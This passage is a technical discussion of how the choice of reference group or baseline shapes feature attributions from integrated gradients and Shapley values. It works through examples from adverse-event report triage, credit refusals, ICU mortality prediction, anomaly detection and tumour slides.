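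The theory fits non-serious predictions less well. Most reports are non-serious, so this outcome rarely surprises anyone. An assessor is more likely to ask about it when something suggested that the report was serious, such as a box ticked by the reporter. Attributions for the classifier's score cannot answer that question. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) raises a similar objection for models that predict a number $f(x)$, where the puzzle is why the observed value $y$ differs from it. It argues that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, all ignore this deviation. For the first two, the reason is easy to see. If we explain $f(x) - y$ and keep $y$ fixed at the baseline, it cancels:

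$$\big(f(x) - y\big) - \big(f(x') - y\big) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The Swedish classifiers do not see the reporter's tick either, so the attributions are the same with and without it.

### A question for each reference group

Merrick and Taly turned the contrastive view into a method for Shapley values. For a group of references $D$, they prove that the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of its Shapley values from each single reference $r$:

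$$\phi_i(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[\phi_i(x, r)\big]$$

Each choice of $D$ therefore answers a different question, and Merrick and Taly want the person who needs the explanation to choose it. The usual choice is all the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says this answers the question "why this output rather than the average output?", even though the average may not be the output of any case. For example, a rule that gives 1 for serious reports and 0 for the others has an average output of 0.37 over the Swedish development reports, but no report has that output.

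One of Merrick and Taly's examples is a refused loan. Their model predicts from five features whether a borrower will default, and they assume that the lender accepts 15% of applications. The model gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, which meant a refusal:

| References | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
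| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Here, a refusal corresponds to a serious prediction, and the accepted applications are the negative class. Merrick and Taly argue that without the contrast, we would wrongly conclude that the last three features did not matter. The changes are too large to be sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007. But the main reason is the same in both rows, so the contrast only adds detail to this explanation.

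Their second example is more relevant to the non-serious class because it explains a negative prediction. The model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a well-educated person a probability of only about 0.06. Merrick and Taly computed the attributions from each reference separately and then grouped the references that led to similar explanations:

| References | Proportion | Average prediction | Marital status | Relationship | Education | Capital gain |
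|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Group A | 55% | 0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 28% | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Group C | 10% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Group D | 4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| Group E | 2% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.47 | +0.01 |

More than half of the references are people with a similarly low prediction, and comparing the person with them explains almost nothing. The informative comparisons are with groups C, D and E, whose predicted incomes are higher. These groups make up only a sixth of the data, so averaging largely obscures their effect. Education appears irrelevant overall, although it counts strongly against a high income in the comparison with one group and slightly in favour of it in the comparison with another.

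### Means, samples and nearest cases

There are three common ways to build a baseline from a class:

- A class mean is one artificial case with the average value of every feature. It is cheap to use but may resemble no real case.
- A sample consists of many real cases from the class.
- A nearest case is the member of the class that is most similar to the input, so the comparison leaves out as many irrelevant differences as possible.

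Expected gradients use a sample, and its composition determines the contrast. With the references in the Swedish study,

$$\mathrm{EG}_i^{\text{all}} = 0.37\,\mathrm{EG}_i^{\text{serious}} + 0.63\,\mathrm{EG}_i^{\text{non-serious}}$$

Almost two thirds of the comparison for a non-serious report is with its own class, as is more than a third for a serious report. That means comparing each report with hundreds of others from the same class, which is not negligible. Each report was also among its own references, but Dürlich and colleagues reasonably considered this negligible, since it is one case in 2,997.

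Contrasting classes conflicts with the advice in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) that a baseline should differ from the input by a similar amount in every feature. Features that differ more tend to get more credit, as white pixels do with a black baseline. Among other options, the paper suggests averaging over baselines that differ from the input by small random amounts. This avoids the bias, but small changes to a clearly non-serious report will usually leave it non-serious, so the comparison cannot show what would make it serious. A contrast between classes needs unequal differences because it is meant to find the features in which the classes differ.

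### Equal numbers of deaths and survivals

Researchers can also keep both classes among the references but change their proportions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested this on records of 44,918 intensive care patients, 8.8% of whom died in hospital. A neural network predicted death from 21 variables, such as age and blood pressure. It had an AUC of 0.827, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. They explained its predictions with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, and compared the results from references with 8.8% deaths to those from references with 50% deaths.

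They argue that the unbalanced references have a low average risk, which probably makes the attributions for patients who died too large. But "too large" assumes that the balanced references are the right comparison. Since 91% of the unbalanced references survived, comparing a patient with them is close to comparing that patient with the negative class, and a patient who died should differ a lot from them.

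Liu and colleagues first plotted the attributions against the values of each variable and marked 14 points that did not fit the overall trend. Eleven disappeared when the researchers balanced the references. Two more disappeared when they also left out most of the survivors to balance the patients being explained. This second step can't have corrected any attributions, because a patient's attributions depend on the model, the references and that patient's own values, not on who else is in the plot. The two patients were presumably among those left out. Some of the 14 points may also have been correct, since an unusual combination of values can give a variable an unusual effect.

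They then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked variables. With the top three, the AUC was 0.733 using the ranking from the original data and 0.747 using the ranking from balanced data. With the top four, the AUCs were 0.756 and 0.770. These were the largest gains, and there were none with twelve or more variables. The 95% confidence interval for the full model, 0.814 to 0.841, is about twice as wide as the largest gain. Balancing may therefore improve the ranking a little, but the test does not show whether it improves the explanation for any one patient.

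### Alarms and the nearest normal case

Anomaly detection has used the negative class as a baseline for years. A detector watches equipment such as an engine and raises an alarm when the measurements are abnormal, and a technician wants to know which ones caused it. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) compares each anomaly with the nearest normal case. Sipple and Youssef developed this into a procedure:

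1. Keep the past observations that the detector considers almost certainly normal.
2. Sort them into clusters and choose some from each, so that different normal states, such as heating and cooling, are all represented.
3. For each alarm, find the nearest of these normal cases.
4. Use integrated gradients between the alarm and that case.

They tested it on a faulty fuel pump in a small aircraft, with 448 abnormal observations of 16 measurements, and on a faulty temperature sensor in a building's ventilation, with 406 observations of 12 measurements. Technicians marked the measurements that were relevant to each fault. If there were $n$ of them, each had a correct share of $1/n$ and all the others had a share of 0. The error is the average absolute difference between the attributions and these correct shares. The last column is not from the paper but follows from this definition:

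| Fault | Integrated gradients from the nearest normal case | SHAP | LIME | Every share set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel pump | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Ventilation | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

The correct shares add up to 1, so an explanation that gives every feature a share of zero has an error of 1/16 or 1/12. Comparing an alarm with the nearest normal case beat both rival methods but was only slightly better than no explanation. The experiment changed the method and the baseline together, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the contrast. Sipple and Youssef acknowledge that the value of a normal baseline needs further study.

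There can be more than one nearest case. In one of Sipple and Youssef's illustrations, an anomaly is equally far from two normal states. Comparing it with one state puts all the blame on the first measurement, and comparing it with the other puts it all on the second. Sipple and Youssef accept both explanations as valid.

The same thing happens with the invented classifier that has weights of 3 for "hospitalised", 2 for "fainted" and −1 for the form heading. Take the non-serious report that contains only the heading. Two of the possible reports that the classifier calls serious differ from it in just two features, and none is closer:

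| Nearest serious report | "Hospitalised" | "Fainted" | Heading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospitalised" only | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| "Hospitalised", "fainted" and the heading | −3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

Both explanations mention the missing "hospitalised", but a tie decides whether the assessor also reads about the heading or about fainting.

### Tumour slides and healthy tissue

The newer *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains tissue slides with a baseline from the opposite class. For a slide with a tumour, it samples baseline patches from slides without one. According to the paper, random references distinguish the classes less well when they come from the same class as the input.

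The method also changes what the attributions add up to. Instead of the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, they sum to its square. With a single logit $z$,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i = \big(z(x) - z(x')\big)^2$$

If $z$ is linear and $a_i$ is the ordinary share of feature $i$, working through the integral gives

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i = a_i \sum_j a_j$$

so every ordinary share is multiplied by the total. This removes the direction of the explanation. In the invented example, the serious report has a logit 5.2 above that of the average non-serious report, and the non-serious report has a logit 3.9 below that of the average serious one. The new totals are about 27 and 15, both positive. A positive share means that a feature helps to separate the case from the other class, whichever class it belongs to.

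The paper reports more informative attributions on slides of breast, kidney and lung cancer. Its test starts with patches from the opposite class, replaces them with the highest-ranked patches from the slide, and measures how soon the model reaches the correct answer. The test and the explanation therefore represent "nothing there" in the same way, which may favour the method. The paper notes that the test works best on slides with tumours, because a few patches can be enough for a positive result. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about how to explain a slide without a tumour.

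### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States face a similar choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the main reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary has long accepted more than one way to select these reasons from a credit score. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

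The two comparisons can lead to different reasons. Suppose an applicant scored 15 points lower for payment history and 8 points lower for income than people who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 8 points for payment history and 14 for income. The main reason is payment history in the first comparison and income in the second. The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to the applicant, because it shows roughly what would have been enough to pass.

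Approvals require no such reasons, presumably because people seldom need to challenge them. But negative predictions can need reasons too. In a model of loan defaults, the positive prediction is the refusal, which can harm the applicant. In the triage of side-effect reports, a serious prediction only moves a report forward, whereas a wrong non-serious prediction can leave an urgent one waiting. If possible harm determines which predictions need reasons, the non-serious prediction needs them.

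### Contrasting a non-serious report with serious ones

A baseline of non-serious reports leaves little to explain in a typical non-serious report, as the worked example showed. Comparing it with serious reports instead, so that each prediction has the opposite class as its baseline, gives credit to missing signs of seriousness, but it makes attributions jump at the threshold. For example, two almost identical reports might have logits of 0.1 and −0.1. With the class means from the worked example, the first has a baseline logit of −2.2 and the second one of 0.9, so their attributions add up to 2.3 and −1.0. Showing both comparisons for every report would avoid the jump. An assessor could then see from the comparison with non-serious reports how unusual the report is for that class, and from the comparison with serious reports what it lacks.

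For text, serious references, like placeholders, cannot add a missing word to the explanation. The Swedish classifiers treat each position in the text as a feature, so expected gradients compare the tenth piece of text in a report with the tenth piece in each reference. An explanation could name a missing ambulance only if the features were statements that are true or false of a report, such as "mentions an ambulance".

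### Differences in style

Contrasting the classes can also highlight non-medical differences, such as the headings in consumers' reports, which seems to defeat the purpose of promoting medically relevant features. However, the contrast only reveals headings that the classifier uses, because integrated gradients and Merrick and Taly's method give no credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. This justifies the contrast for a developer looking for faults, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to decide about a patient's report.

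One could compare consumers' reports only with other consumers' reports. If the report and all the references contain the heading, the heading's share in the invented classifier is exactly 0, and the explanation consists only of medical words. The explanation is then easier for the assessor to read, but it no longer shows that the classifier lowers the score of every report with the heading. Developers would therefore also need the unmatched comparison to see this fault, and only changing the classifier can remove it.

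### Who chooses the comparison

The most general worry is that whoever chooses the reference group also determines the explanation. A lender who wanted to avoid mentioning income could look for a group in which income makes little difference. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask for an explanation have an alternative outcome in mind, but calls the reference distribution the trickiest component to choose. Even "non-serious reports" could mean last year's non-serious reports, those from consumers, or those about the same medicine.

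Neutral baselines have this problem too. In Sarpong and Commey's survey, every reference is an answer to the question "compared to what?", and a row of mask tokens is one such answer. People can at least understand and dispute the description of a contrast group. An applicant can object to being compared with all applicants, but hardly anyone outside machine learning could judge whether a row of masks is a fair comparison.

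Even a well-chosen reference group can give a misleading average. Merrick and Taly explained why a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The time of day had an average attribution of only about 3 rentals over all references, because its positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled. Yet it had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references. With a random sample of 100 references, its estimated average attribution was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Merrick and Taly recommend checking how much attributions vary between references before relying on the average.
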